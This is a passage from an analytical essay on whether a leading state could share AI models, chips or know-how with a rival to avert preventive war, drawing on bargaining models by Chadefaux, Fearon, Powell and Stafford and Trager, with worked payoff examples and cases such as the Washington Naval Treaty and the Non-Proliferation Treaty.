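One of Chadefaux's historical cases is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War, the United States was building a navy "second to none", which alarmed Britain, then the leading naval power. Under the treaty, five countries limited their fleets. The agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones, and the United States gave up a lead it could have afforded to build. It is hard to know whether this prevented a war, since Britain and the United States might never have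 fought anyway. The treaty also did not last, because Japan, another signatory, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 is closer to sharing. France and Germany placed two industries essential to war under a common authority, which could monitor production and impose fines but could not use force. Unlike the restrictions of the Versailles treaty, this arrangement let Germany keep growing, and it gave France early warning if that growth turned towards rearmament.

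Chadefaux argues that such bargains are more common than they look, because many states hold back quietly to avoid alarming others. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a state that stops building ships may have wanted to reassure its neighbours or may have run out of money.

### When the bargain fails

A state can scrap a ship but cannot give up its know-how, training or morale. Chadefaux thinks this problem is less serious than it seems, because these things win wars mainly in combination with material strength, which a state can reduce further to compensate. In AI, the equivalent of material strength could be compute. A leader that discovered a better training method could not forget it, but it could limit the chips it used the method on. It could also tell the laggard about the method, which is an advantage of sharing over disarmament.

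Some capabilities arrive in a single jump, with no smaller step available. Chadefaux's example is a country's first nuclear weapon. If AI capability jumped in the same way, every possible transfer might either leave p′ far below 0.32 or make the laggard strong enough that the leader had reason to fear it.

Unlike a battleship, AI would also make its owner rich as well as strong. A leader may be willing to forgo a military advantage but not the economic growth that comes with it. Chadefaux suggests that China, for instance, might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours. When the same thing brings both wealth and power, war becomes possible again if the two states differ in patience. A declining state that cares a great deal about its future will demand a large concession now, and an impatient rising state will refuse.

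Chadefaux guesses that autocracies are more patient than democracies, so the most dangerous pair would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. China and the United States would roughly fit that description if the American lead in AI widened. But a government's patience is hard to observe, as Chadefaux admits, so this is a weak basis for prediction.

Narrowing the gap with one rival can create problems with other countries. In Chadefaux's three-player model, a rising state that weakens itself to satisfy one neighbour also loses bargaining power against another, so it may prefer war. The United States could avoid weakening itself by strengthening China instead, but Japan and India would then face a stronger China and might fear their own decline.

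Domestic politics can also undo an agreement. In 1930 Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty. The army and many right-wing politicians saw this as treason, and a would-be assassin attacked him later that year. Even if a leader survives the backlash, the next one may abandon the agreed schedule.

A broken schedule would matter a great deal for AI because a single transfer is not enough. The laggard's chance of winning must not drop sharply in any later period either, and a model shared today will soon be out of date. A promise to share next year's model has the same commitment problem as any other promise, because the leader may be much stronger by then. To solve this, the leader has to transfer something lasting before the shift or give up its ability to stop sharing.

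Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has been used for, or block certain uses. Two rivals could use such chips to enforce limits on the size of models or the computing power used to train them. A leader could also place a model on the laggard's chips so that the laggard could use it privately but not copy it, and the leader could not withdraw it. Aarne and Petrie think such controlled transfers could help solve commitment problems.

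They also call a guaranteed balance of power "a big ask", since the leader would be giving up a very significant advantage. Their limits on inputs would also be imperfect, because better algorithms would get more out of the same chips, and a country with more compute could put more AI systems to work on finding such algorithms. They expect a lagging state to press for such a guarantee early, while it still has military and economic leverage. The example supports this, since the laggard can threaten a war worth 3 at p = 0.40 but has no credible threat at p = 0.05.

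### What the model leaves out

In the example, both states know exactly what p′ will be, which no real government would. Bas and Coe show that states decide based on the shift in power they expect, so a laggard may attack because it expects a breakthrough that never comes, or wait because it doesn't expect one and then be surprised.

The example can include this kind of doubt. Suppose the breakthrough either comes next period, leaving the laggard's odds at 0.05, or never comes, leaving them at 0.40. The laggard attacks if it thinks the chance of a breakthrough is above about 26 per cent. If sharing would raise its odds after a breakthrough from 0.05 to 0.25, it would attack only if it thought that chance was above about 52 per cent. Partial sharing can therefore prevent an attack when the breakthrough is uncertain, even though the same amount of sharing would be too little to keep the peace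 if the breakthrough were certain.

Disagreement is harder to deal with. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles, and that current measures of it are imprecise. The leader might believe that its transfer had left p′ at 0.35 while the laggard believed it was 0.10. The laggard would act on its own estimate, so a transfer it could not evaluate might do very little to reassure it.

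Secrecy strengthens the reason to attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that peace holds when military investments are completely visible, because the threat of attack deters a state from making investments that would shift the balance of power. When a state can hide its investments, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the weapon is being built. So to reassure the laggard, a leader that shared its models would also have to open its research to inspection.

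The example also assumes that the two states want the same prize and that both know it. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising one is hostile and can respond with limited containment instead of war. This option reduces the rising state's incentive to feign friendliness, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. Even when the shift in power is large, preventive war is rational in the model only if the declining state knows that the other's goals are incompatible with its own. A laggard that was merely uncertain about American intentions would therefore have an alternative to attacking, even without a share of the technology.

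It is also unclear how often power shifts fast enough to cause a war in this way. In the later chapter, Powell concedes that the shift seems to need to be very large, and that states can offset part of it by spending more on arms. The chapter's best statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from American state politics, where parties about to lose power try to lock in their policies, and this is weak evidence about war between great powers. Very rapid progress in AI might produce a large enough shift, but the bargaining theory cannot predict whether it will.

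A balance of power is expensive to maintain, but the example leaves out arms spending. Powell's 2006 article quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Two states with equally good AI might face similar costs, and one might decide that a war now would be cheaper than continued deterrence.

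Equal technology would not remove the advantage of striking first, either. Suppose each side would win half the time in an ordinary war, but 65 per cent of the time if it attacked by surprise. After subtracting the 0.10 that each side loses by fighting, each would want at least 0.55 of the prize to refrain from attacking. Together they would want 1.10, which is more than the whole prize, so no division would satisfy both. If AI made surprise attacks on computer networks or weapons much more effective, two states with identical systems could still have a reason to fight.

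## Why might the leader regret a transfer it cannot take back?

Sharing AI to calm a rival also strengthens that rival in every later dispute. Suppose the United States gave China the weights of its best model to prevent an attack. China could use the model to improve its cyberweapons and factories, then come back a year later to ask for the next model, an end to chip controls or American neutrality over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might sincerely promise to make no further demands, but nothing would hold them to that promise once their country was stronger. This is the same commitment problem that makes an American promise of restraint hard to believe.

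### How one concession leads to another

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studies this problem using territory, which is valuable in itself and also helps a state fight. Two states, a claimant and a holder, divide a stretch of land. In each period the claimant announces a new division, and the holder either accepts it or goes to war. War is destructive and eliminates the loser. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period, so land the claimant gains now improves its chances in a later war. Each state knows exactly how strong the other is, what it wants and how much war would hurt it. In the AI case, the claimant would be the laggard asking for technology and the holder would be the leader.

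Accepting a demand gives the holder another period of peace but leaves it weaker in the next one. Fearon finds that the holder neither fights at the first demand nor loses everything very quickly. In each period, the claimant asks for an amount just small enough that the holder prefers losing it to fighting. Fearon compares this to "salami tactics".

Suppose that the holder would lose the equivalent of one period's whole prize by fighting a war, that the discount factor is again 0.9, and that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. If the land had no military value, the claimant could take an extra tenth of it at once but would then have to stop. Because the land does add military strength, the holder resists harder, and the claimant gets only a hundredth each period but never has to stop. After ten periods it has gained the same tenth, and if the two states began with half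 each, the holder has no land left after 50.

The holder is therefore more stubborn about giving up land because land brings future power, but this stubbornness doesn't save it. A leader might likewise refuse to hand over its best model but agree to a series of smaller requests, each too minor to fight over, and end up with no lead.

Whether the slices continue until one state is gone depends on how much a little extra land improves a state's chances in war when the two states are roughly equal. If it helps only slightly (what Fearon calls defence dominance), concessions lead to a stable and fairly even division. If it helps a lot (offence dominance), a state that starts out clearly weaker loses nearly everything, because each concession makes the next one harder to refuse.

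AI that speeds up AI research would have an effect like offence dominance, since a small gain in capability would bring further gains. Secure nuclear weapons would have the opposite effect, and Fearon notes that many scholars think they favour defence among the major powers. A leader with such weapons could probably survive a few bad bargains, but a laggard that also has them needs the technology less.

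The case for sharing AI is stronger than the case for ceding land, because a leader that shares its model keeps its own copy and can still get rich from it, while a state that cedes a province can no longer use it. The leader loses relative advantage, which matters only in disputes with that rival.

### When the model gives peace and when it gives war

Fearon proves that war never happens in this model under three conditions:

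- Neither state enjoys risk for its own sake.
- The states can cut the land into slices as thin as they like.
- A slightly larger share brings only a slightly better chance of winning, with no sudden jumps.

Fearon also assumes that both states are equally patient, and Chadefaux shows that the result can fail without this.

If one of the three conditions fails, war is possible, but only if one state is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight now than accept the present division forever. For example, the smallest possible concession might be something the states cannot divide, such as an island. A holder that cares enough about the future will fight rather than give up even something small, because the loss would weaken it in every later negotiation. Fearon then expects war when power is moderately unbalanced, and peace when it is roughly even or extremely unbalanced, because neither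 state is dissatisfied in those two cases.

A sudden jump in military strength has a similar effect. Fearon's examples include gaining the far bank of a river or high ground such as the Golan Heights. A claimant might be content with a narrow strip across the river, and both states would prefer that to war. But the claimant could threaten the holder's capital from that strip, so it would then have reason to demand more. The holder knows this and fights, even though neither side has misjudged the other's strength or intentions.

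In symbols, let x be the claimant's present share, p its chance of winning now, and p⁺ its chance just after the jump. Let c be the holder's cost of war, paid once, and d the discount factor. If the claimant is dissatisfied, the holder fights when

(1 − d) × x + d × p⁺ − p > (1 − d)² × c.

With d = 0.9 and a war cost of 1 for each side, a claimant with half the land and a 65 per cent chance of winning would be dissatisfied. The holder would fight if the next slice raised the claimant's chance above about 68 per cent.

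Powell thinks this overstates how easily war breaks out. In Fearon's model, war causes only a one-time loss, which matters little to a very patient state. Powell assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction f of everything in dispute. War between patient states is then certain only if the jump is at least f/(1 − f). The jump would have to be at least about 11 percentage points if war destroyed a tenth of what is in dispute, and about 43 points if it destroyed 30 per cent.

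A transfer of AI might not involve such a jump. The leader can offer an older model, fewer chips or access for fewer users, so it can choose fairly small transfers. But a model just good enough to do AI research by itself might change the recipient's prospects far more than a slightly worse one. Delaney would be surprised by a leap in capability, given how steady progress has been.

A jump that officials only imagine could also cause a war. Fearon mentions the political scientist Harrison Wagner's suggestion that people do not think in smooth probabilities. They may believe they have a chance with what they hold now, but that any further concession would mean certain defeat. A government that saw superintelligence as a finishing line might think this way about sharing the last model before it.

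### How much sharing would be too much

The recipient's growing strength limits how much the leader can safely share. In the worked example, the leader would win a war today with probability 0.60, and the laggard with probability 0.40. After subtracting the 0.10 lost by fighting, the leader can expect 0.50 per period from a war now, or 5 in total.

A transfer determines p′, the laggard's chance of winning in any later period. If the two states keep the peace, the leader will later concede p′ − 0.1 per period and keep 1.1 − p′. When p′ is above about 0.43, the laggard's future is good enough that it will keep the peace today without any concession. The leader then expects a total of

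1 + 9 × (1.1 − p′).

This is less than 5 if p′ is above about 0.66. The leader would then do better to fight at once, while it still had a 60 per cent chance of winning, than to let the transfer take effect. The laggard attacks if p′ is below about 0.32, so peace requires p′ to be between about 0.32 and 0.66.

| Laggard's later chance of winning (p′) | Leader's average payoff per period | Result |
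|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 from war | The laggard attacks |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | Peace |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | Peace |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | Peace |
| 0.70 | 0.46 from peace, 0.50 from war | The leader prefers to attack |

These limits assume that the leader still bargains hard after the transfer. If the laggard instead kept everything saved by avoiding war later, the range for peace would be about 0.12 to 0.46. Only a transfer that left p′ between 0.32 and 0.46 would keep the peace in both cases. That range includes 0.40, the laggard's present chance, so the safest transfer would roughly preserve the existing balance.

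Laboratory evidence suggests that people respond to shifts in power in roughly this way. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a two-stage bargaining game in which one player's odds of winning a fight rose between the stages. The declining player started fewer wars when the shift was smaller or when the rising player could make a binding commitment. This supports sharing to limit the leader's rise, but too large a transfer would shift power towards the rival instead. Laboratory players also have far less to lose than governments do.

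A recipient might hold back to avoid alarming the leader. Chadefaux cites Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French foreign minister who rebuilt the navy to only two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke a preventive attack. Britain could count French ships, but American officials would find it much harder to tell how much Chinese laboratories had gained from a shared model. A leader that aimed for a p′ of 0.50 and missed by 0.20 in either direction would end up at war.

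### How likely would an attack have to be?

Even with a perfectly judged transfer, the leader gives up a lot. The laggard could get 3 in total by fighting today, so the leader has to leave it at least that much of the 10 available. By sharing just enough, the leader keeps the other 7, or 0.70 per period on average. If the leader shares nothing and the laggard does not attack, the laggard's later threats gain it nothing and the leader keeps 1.0 per period. If the laggard does attack, the leader gets 0.50.

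Let a be the chance of an attack if the leader shares nothing. Sharing is worthwhile if

0.70 > 1.0 × (1 − a) + 0.50 × a,

that is, if a is above 60 per cent. A laggard that expected its chance of winning to collapse would attack for certain in the example. A real leader cannot be sure that its rival expects this, because the rival may doubt that a breakthrough is coming or trust its nuclear weapons to protect it.

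Published estimates do not reach 60 per cent. Delaney's figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China would cause a six-month delay, but much of that chance comes from sabotage, which would hurt the leader less than a war. If sabotage left the leader with 0.80 per period, the leader should never accept 0.70 to prevent it, however likely the sabotage was.

A more destructive war would strengthen the case for sharing. If war reduced the leader's payoff by 0.60 per period instead of 0.10, its expected payoff from fighting would be zero, and the break-even chance would fall to 30 per cent. But sharing might not prevent every attack. If a 10 per cent chance of attack remained after sharing, with the original loss of 0.10 from war, the break-even chance would rise to 64 per cent.

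The difference between 1.0 and 0.70 is the bargaining power the leader gives up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for keeping it. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms from authoritarian states. It also expects talks with China about AI safety to go best when the American advantage is large. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese competitors, but its argument is plausible. A two-year lead might also persuade Beijing that it had to act, so keeping the lead makes sense only if the added bargaining power is worth that risk.

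Domestic politics makes such a transfer harder for a leader to make. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China on the pace of AI development. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but Friedman thinks these are the terms Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see an agreement that kept a decisive American advantage as containment.

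### Which transfers could the leader withdraw?

A leader that could take back a transfer would have less to regret, because it could correct a mistake or punish a laggard that broke its promises. But the laggard would know that the leader could change its mind. Suppose sharing raises p′ to 0.40, but the leader may cancel the transfer next period and return p′ to 0.05. As with the uncertain breakthrough, the laggard would attack if it thought the chance of cancellation was above about 26 per cent.

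The leader can close a hosted account in minutes, but the recipient keeps the software, research results and distilled models it has already obtained. The threat to cut off access therefore weakens as the recipient collects more results and trains its own models.

Future chip deliveries give the leader more lasting influence, because a country that uses AI throughout its economy needs more chips every year. Anthropic cites a projection, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right, China could not quickly replace cancelled deliveries.

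This influence lasts only while China needs American chips. *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that the American advantage depends on other countries continuing to build on American technology. Selling chips might therefore keep China dependent for longer than refusing to sell them would. But Anthropic points out that Beijing was investing heavily in its own chip industry years before the export controls. Sales might delay Chinese independence but not prevent it.

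Installed chips are much harder to take back. Short of sabotage or bombing, the leader could switch them off only if it had built in a way to do so beforehand. Aarne and Petrie discuss an operating licence, a permission that a chip needs to keep running. If the United States alone could issue licences, it could shut down a Chinese data centre almost as easily as a hosted account, so China would have little reason to trust the arrangement.

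Aarne and Petrie therefore consider giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI compute. The lagging bloc could use this power to press the leader to slow down or share more. The critique *AI 2040* says Plan A has a cruder version, in which each side could destroy the other's compute if it accepted the loss of its own. Licences would work only if neither side could tamper with the chips or hide a back door in the design. A country able to make its own chips could also gradually leave the system.

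A leader cannot take back model weights once others have copied them. If it publishes the weights, it also loses control over their use because, as Anthropic notes, anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. The damage is limited as long as copies go out of date, but a model able to design its own successor would not go out of date in the same way.

Even a model locked inside secure chips might be stolen, and Aarne and Petrie warn that this might require breaking into only one device. A leader would be wise to treat weights shared this way as given away.

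Shared know-how can't be taken back either, and it is harder to hand over in measured amounts. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), talks on non-technical subjects, such as risk management or which dangers should cause concern, are less likely to help Chinese AI development. Technical talks can leak sensitive details even when they are about safety. Publishing all research would share much more. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post by an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, favors the idea but acknowledges that the United States would give up "a huge chunk" of its lead over China.

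The leader keeps some influence even after a permanent transfer, because weights and know-how are of limited use without compute. Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but do not replace it. The United States could therefore permanently share a training method and still raise or lower p′ by changing the supply of chips. This would make an overly generous transfer less dangerous, although China would still have to worry about its next delivery of chips.

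The conditions on a permanent transfer may also expire long before the benefits do. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) cites the New START nuclear treaty, which broke down in 2023 over Ukraine and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. A laggard that received model weights in return for inspections would still have the weights after the inspections ended.

### What if the lead is disappearing anyway?

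The main reply to this objection is that the leader may soon lose its lead anyway, if Asia Society is right about copying. If China would have an equally good model in six months without American help, the United States would give up only six months of advantage by sharing its own. The post *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* adds that theft makes a lead less valuable, because a winner whose weights are easy to steal will not stay ahead for long.

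In the example, the break-even figure is 60 per cent if a leader that shares nothing and avoids an attack keeps the whole prize for ever. Suppose instead that the laggard will catch up after a few periods, and that the leader will then get only 0.70 per period, as it would have by sharing.

| How long the leader would keep the whole prize | Extra value of not sharing, if there is no attack | Break-even chance of attack |
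|---|---|---|
| For ever | 3.00 | 60% |
| Five periods | 1.23 | 38% |
| Two periods | 0.57 | 22% |

The leader therefore gives up much less by sharing when its lead is short. However, a laggard that expects to catch up soon also has less reason to attack, so the actual chance of an attack might fall below even the lower break-even figure. The laggard would also be less grateful for a model it was about to match.

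The leader may be the more dangerous side. Suppose the laggard's chance of winning is 0.05 now but will return to 0.40 next period. The leader could then expect a total of 8.5 from attacking at once and 7.3 from keeping the peace. Sharing before such a lead appeared would remove the leader's temptation to use it. This is a stronger argument for early sharing than the laggard's fear, since Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. But the leader would have to restrain itself while it still expected to gain from not doing so.

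The reply is also more convincing for models than for compute. *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes Chinese and American models as approaching parity, but argues that compute will decide the competition and that the United States can still win it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that the United States had roughly ten times China's compute, enough to run about ten times as many AI systems, including for AI research. Giving China a model it would soon match anyway would preserve this advantage, whereas sending it large numbers of chips would shrink it.

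The lead in compute may not last either. City Journal, a policy magazine, calls it tenuous because most of the computing capacity for the 2030s has not been built yet. Anthropic expects the lead to grow if the United States enforces its controls, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. If Anthropic is right, the leader's bargaining power is growing and the reply fails.

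The case for sharing is strongest when the laggard will soon catch up without help and a few months' advantage is worth little. Those conditions could change quickly if AI took over much of AI research, and a leader that had just given away its best model because the gap was closing might soon regret it.

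## Can a leader trade technology for a rival's restraint?

A leader that gives its technology away loses bargaining power, but it might be able to trade the technology for something, most obviously the laggard's agreement to stop trying to build the most dangerous systems itself. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) work out when two rivals would both keep such a bargain with nobody to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.

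### The terms of the bargain

The model has two states with different amounts of basic AI knowledge, and each discovery adds one unit. At some unknown level of knowledge, the next discovery produces transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation for good. Each period has three steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident or a tool that terrorists can misuse, which harms both states equally.
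3. The state in front decides how much of its extra knowledge to hand over.

Each unit of knowledge is useful immediately. The two states split the benefit of any unit they both have, while a unit held by only one state benefits only that state. In every period after the first state reaches transformative AI, that state gets a prize and the other incurs a penalty.

Without an agreement, the leader and the laggard may race to the end, or the laggard may give up once it falls too far behind. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older unit of technology each time it makes a new discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a unit or the laggard does any research, the agreement ends for good and both act as they would have without it.

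The laggard learns roughly as fast as it would from its own research, without paying for it. It also avoids the leader's mistakes, because the leader passes on only what it has already tried. The leader gives up some exclusive benefits, but the laggard can no longer overtake it or cause failures of its own.

In Fearon's model of territory, each concession weakens the state that makes it. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader hands over an old discovery only after making a new one, so it keeps its lead. But they assume that extra knowledge does not speed up research. If a shared AI model could do AI research, the laggard might be much better placed to race after five years of the agreement than at the start, even if the gap in discoveries stayed the same.

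### Why money may not work

The leader could instead pay the laggard not to do research. Suppose the laggard starts three discoveries behind and would give up without payment if it fell six behind. While it is being paid, the laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, so each of the leader's discoveries widens the gap. At a gap of six, the leader could stop paying and the laggard still wouldn't race. At a gap of five, the laggard would see that its payments were about to end and might start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would expect this and stop paying at five, so the laggard would have reason to race at four. The same reasoning applies at three, where they start, so the two never reach an agreement.

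Sharing technology with the laggard keeps it close enough to resume the race. Its threat to do so is as strong in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. A single large payment would not secure the laggard's restraint, because it could take the money and carry on with its research.

Money works in some cases, including some where technology does not. If discoveries are rare, even a laggard one discovery away from losing its payments can expect to receive them for a long time. Technology works better when discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is a long way off. AI progress is certainly fast enough to meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful if transformative AI is expected within a few years.

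Hosted access is closer to money in this respect, because the laggard would still fall behind as a developer.

### How far behind the laggard must be

Stafford and Trager find that when the benefits of basic AI are small, a larger gap between leader and laggard makes a race easier to avoid, because a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a bargain. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. When basic AI is more valuable, the laggard may keep doing research however far behind it is, and a bargain may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. This is the "Goldilocks" effect.

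In one example, research produces a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. The winner gains 1 in every later period and the loser loses 4.

| Laggard's distance behind | What the leader prefers | What the laggard prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | Sharing | Racing | Race |
| Two discoveries | Sharing | Accepting the bargain | Bargain |
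| Three or more | Withholding | Accepting the bargain | Race |

A laggard one discovery behind races because it has a good chance of winning, and winning instead of losing would raise its payoff by 5 in every later period. Doing its own research would lower its payoff by 1.25 per period, including the expected damage from failures. When the laggard is two discoveries behind, its chances of winning are poor enough that it prefers free technology.

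When the laggard is three steps behind, the leader is no longer worried enough to share. The leader gains 0.45 per period forever from each discovery it keeps to itself. The laggard's failures would reduce the leader's payoff by an expected 0.25 per period, but only until someone reached transformative AI, which would take about 25 periods on average.

If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, no bargain is possible at any gap between leader and laggard. The laggard would always accept one, but the leader would have too little to fear from a race to agree. Higher stakes can therefore make an agreement easier, because they give the leader a reason to share technology.

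For the United States and China, this means that Washington would have no reason to share if the American lead were very large, and Beijing would have no reason to stop if it were very small. Nobody knows how large a lead two discoveries would be in practice. There may also be no gap at which both sides would keep the agreement. This would happen if basic AI were valuable enough, which is a serious possibility given AI's commercial value.

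### What the laggard gives up

The leader always wins under this bargain. It does not share the final discovery, so in every later period the laggard suffers the penalty for losing. Stafford and Trager leave war and sabotage out of the model and suggest adding them in later work.

This omission matters a great deal if the purpose is to prevent an attack. The agreement could keep the gap between the two states steady for years and then end in the sudden shift of power that Powell's theory associates with war. It gives the laggard a reason not to race but no protection against what the winner might do, and a laggard with no hope of winning might still be able to destroy the leader's data centres.

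The leader could also promise to share the gains from winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that sharing enough of these gains, for example through clauses that require the winner to distribute part of its windfall, would remove the winner-takes-all incentive to race. Between states, however, such a promise would raise the commitment problem again.

### Cheating on the agreement

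The laggard could cheat by doing research in secret, or the leader by hiding its discoveries. Stafford and Trager examine these possibilities separately.

When research is hidden, the laggard can keep taking the leader's technology while working towards transformative AI. As long as the laggard doesn't openly use what it finds, the leader learns of the cheating only if the research causes a failure. Cheating sometimes benefits the laggard, and the leader then refuses to share. But if transformative AI is likely to take a long time, or failures are common or severe, the laggard does better to keep its word even though the leader cannot check.

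If the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, it cannot tell whether the leader owes it anything. The leader therefore hands over one unit of technology on a fixed schedule, say every five periods. This can work too, but an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share when a transfer is due. The laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating, so the agreement collapses.

In each case, one side still sees everything the other does. The United States and China might each see only part of what the other does, and these results do not show that a bargain would hold in that situation.

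Cheating has some practical limits. A leader can hide an advance only by keeping it out of products, and a large secret programme would need staff and equipment that a rival might notice. Stafford and Trager also suggest a simple rule for what the leader owes: all its research up to a certain date. That would make the schedule clear, but the laggard would still need a way to tell whether anything was missing.

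### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of weapons technology to countries that didn't have nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else.

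The superpowers had reason to take the objections seriously, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objecting countries could develop nuclear weapons within a decade. They began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Members without nuclear weapons also accept IAEA inspections.

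In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within ten years. There are now nine, although about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager give the Non-Proliferation Treaty part of the credit, but recognise that protection by nuclear-armed allies also mattered.

Critics reply that civilian help spreads the ability to build weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Kroenig, by Fuhrmann, and by Brown and Kaplow as evidence that countries receiving nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons and eventually acquire them. But Fuhrmann also finds that countries that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme. Both findings could be true, since reactor training might help a country build a bomb while the treaty gave it a reason not to.

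The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager answer that the promise of assistance was essential to winning over the other countries, whatever Washington intended. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who finds that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. This is good evidence that offering technology can persuade countries to sign, but weaker evidence that it persuades them to give up a bomb they would otherwise have built.

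The treaty is also a poor match for a bargain between the United States and China. The two superpowers used it to seek restraint from weaker countries rather than from each other, and they continued their own arms race. A country such as Egypt could also use a power reactor without catching up with either superpower, whereas basic AI knowledge leads the lagging country directly towards the breakthrough it is supposed to renounce.

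Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, admits in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the non-proliferation system failed to stop several countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. He still calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

### When a close race makes states careless

In Stafford and Trager's model, research has a fixed chance of causing a failure. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead let states choose how careful to be. Each state starts with a given capability and can give up some performance in the race to make its system safer. The winner deploys its system, which either works or causes a disaster for everyone.

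The danger depends on the leader's advantage in capability, Δ, and on enmity, η. Enmity measures how bad it would be for a state if its rival won, where 1 means as bad as a disaster. If both states know each other's capability and the better performer always wins, the leader chooses a safety level of

Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1.

This is also the probability that the leader's system works without a disaster. With enmity at 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero for a lead of 0.9, 50 per cent for a lead of 0.45 and 90 per cent for a lead of 0.09. A state that is far ahead can be careful and still win, but one that is barely ahead has to give up nearly all its safety.

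Sharing could make states less careful, both by narrowing the gap between them and by letting them know that it is narrow. A state that is unsure of its rival's strength may be more careful than one that knows the race is close. However, secrecy is safer only when a small advantage in performance almost guarantees victory. If luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners, and openness becomes safer because it discourages states that are far behind from taking risks.

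Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the role of decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States later went ahead with the first test despite physicist Edward Teller's earlier fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the war with Germany could also explain the change.

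In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's tests can cause one too, both states invest less in safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. A leader that shared its technology might therefore face a closer rival capable of more dangerous tests if the laggard kept racing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues still see technology-sharing agreements as a way to keep weak laggards out of the race. They read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case where the gap was so wide, and so well known, that racing would have been futile for most countries. Stafford and Trager instead emphasise that several countries were close enough to threaten the superpowers. Robert Trager co-wrote both papers. The treaty fits either reading, so it doesn't show what size of gap is best.

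### Why falling behind can also be dangerous

A laggard may take more risks because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a new technology at once or wait until they understand it better. In the model, the most powerful version a state can build is also the most likely to cause a disaster, but a state that has learned more can build an equally powerful version more safely.

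In one example, a laggard that deploys the best system it can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster on each attempt. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful system with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A desperate laggard would take the 11 per cent risk now, so helping it to catch up would make the race safer.

This holds only if the laggard strongly fears losing and its weaker technology gives it a reasonable chance of winning. A laggard that is less hostile or less capable is better off waiting. Helping it catch up would make the race more dangerous, because it would then start deploying systems too. The paper warns against treating this result as a general case for narrowing gaps. Reducing enmity is a safer policy, since it never raises the risk of disaster in the model.

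Sharing safety research has a similar complication. In an example with low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version it can build when that carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If better safety methods reduce that chance to just under 17 per cent, both states use it at every stage, and the overall risk rises. A larger improvement would bring the risk back down. A leader that shared a partial safety fix could therefore encourage its rival to deploy a system the rival would otherwise not have used.

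### Pausing while a rival catches up

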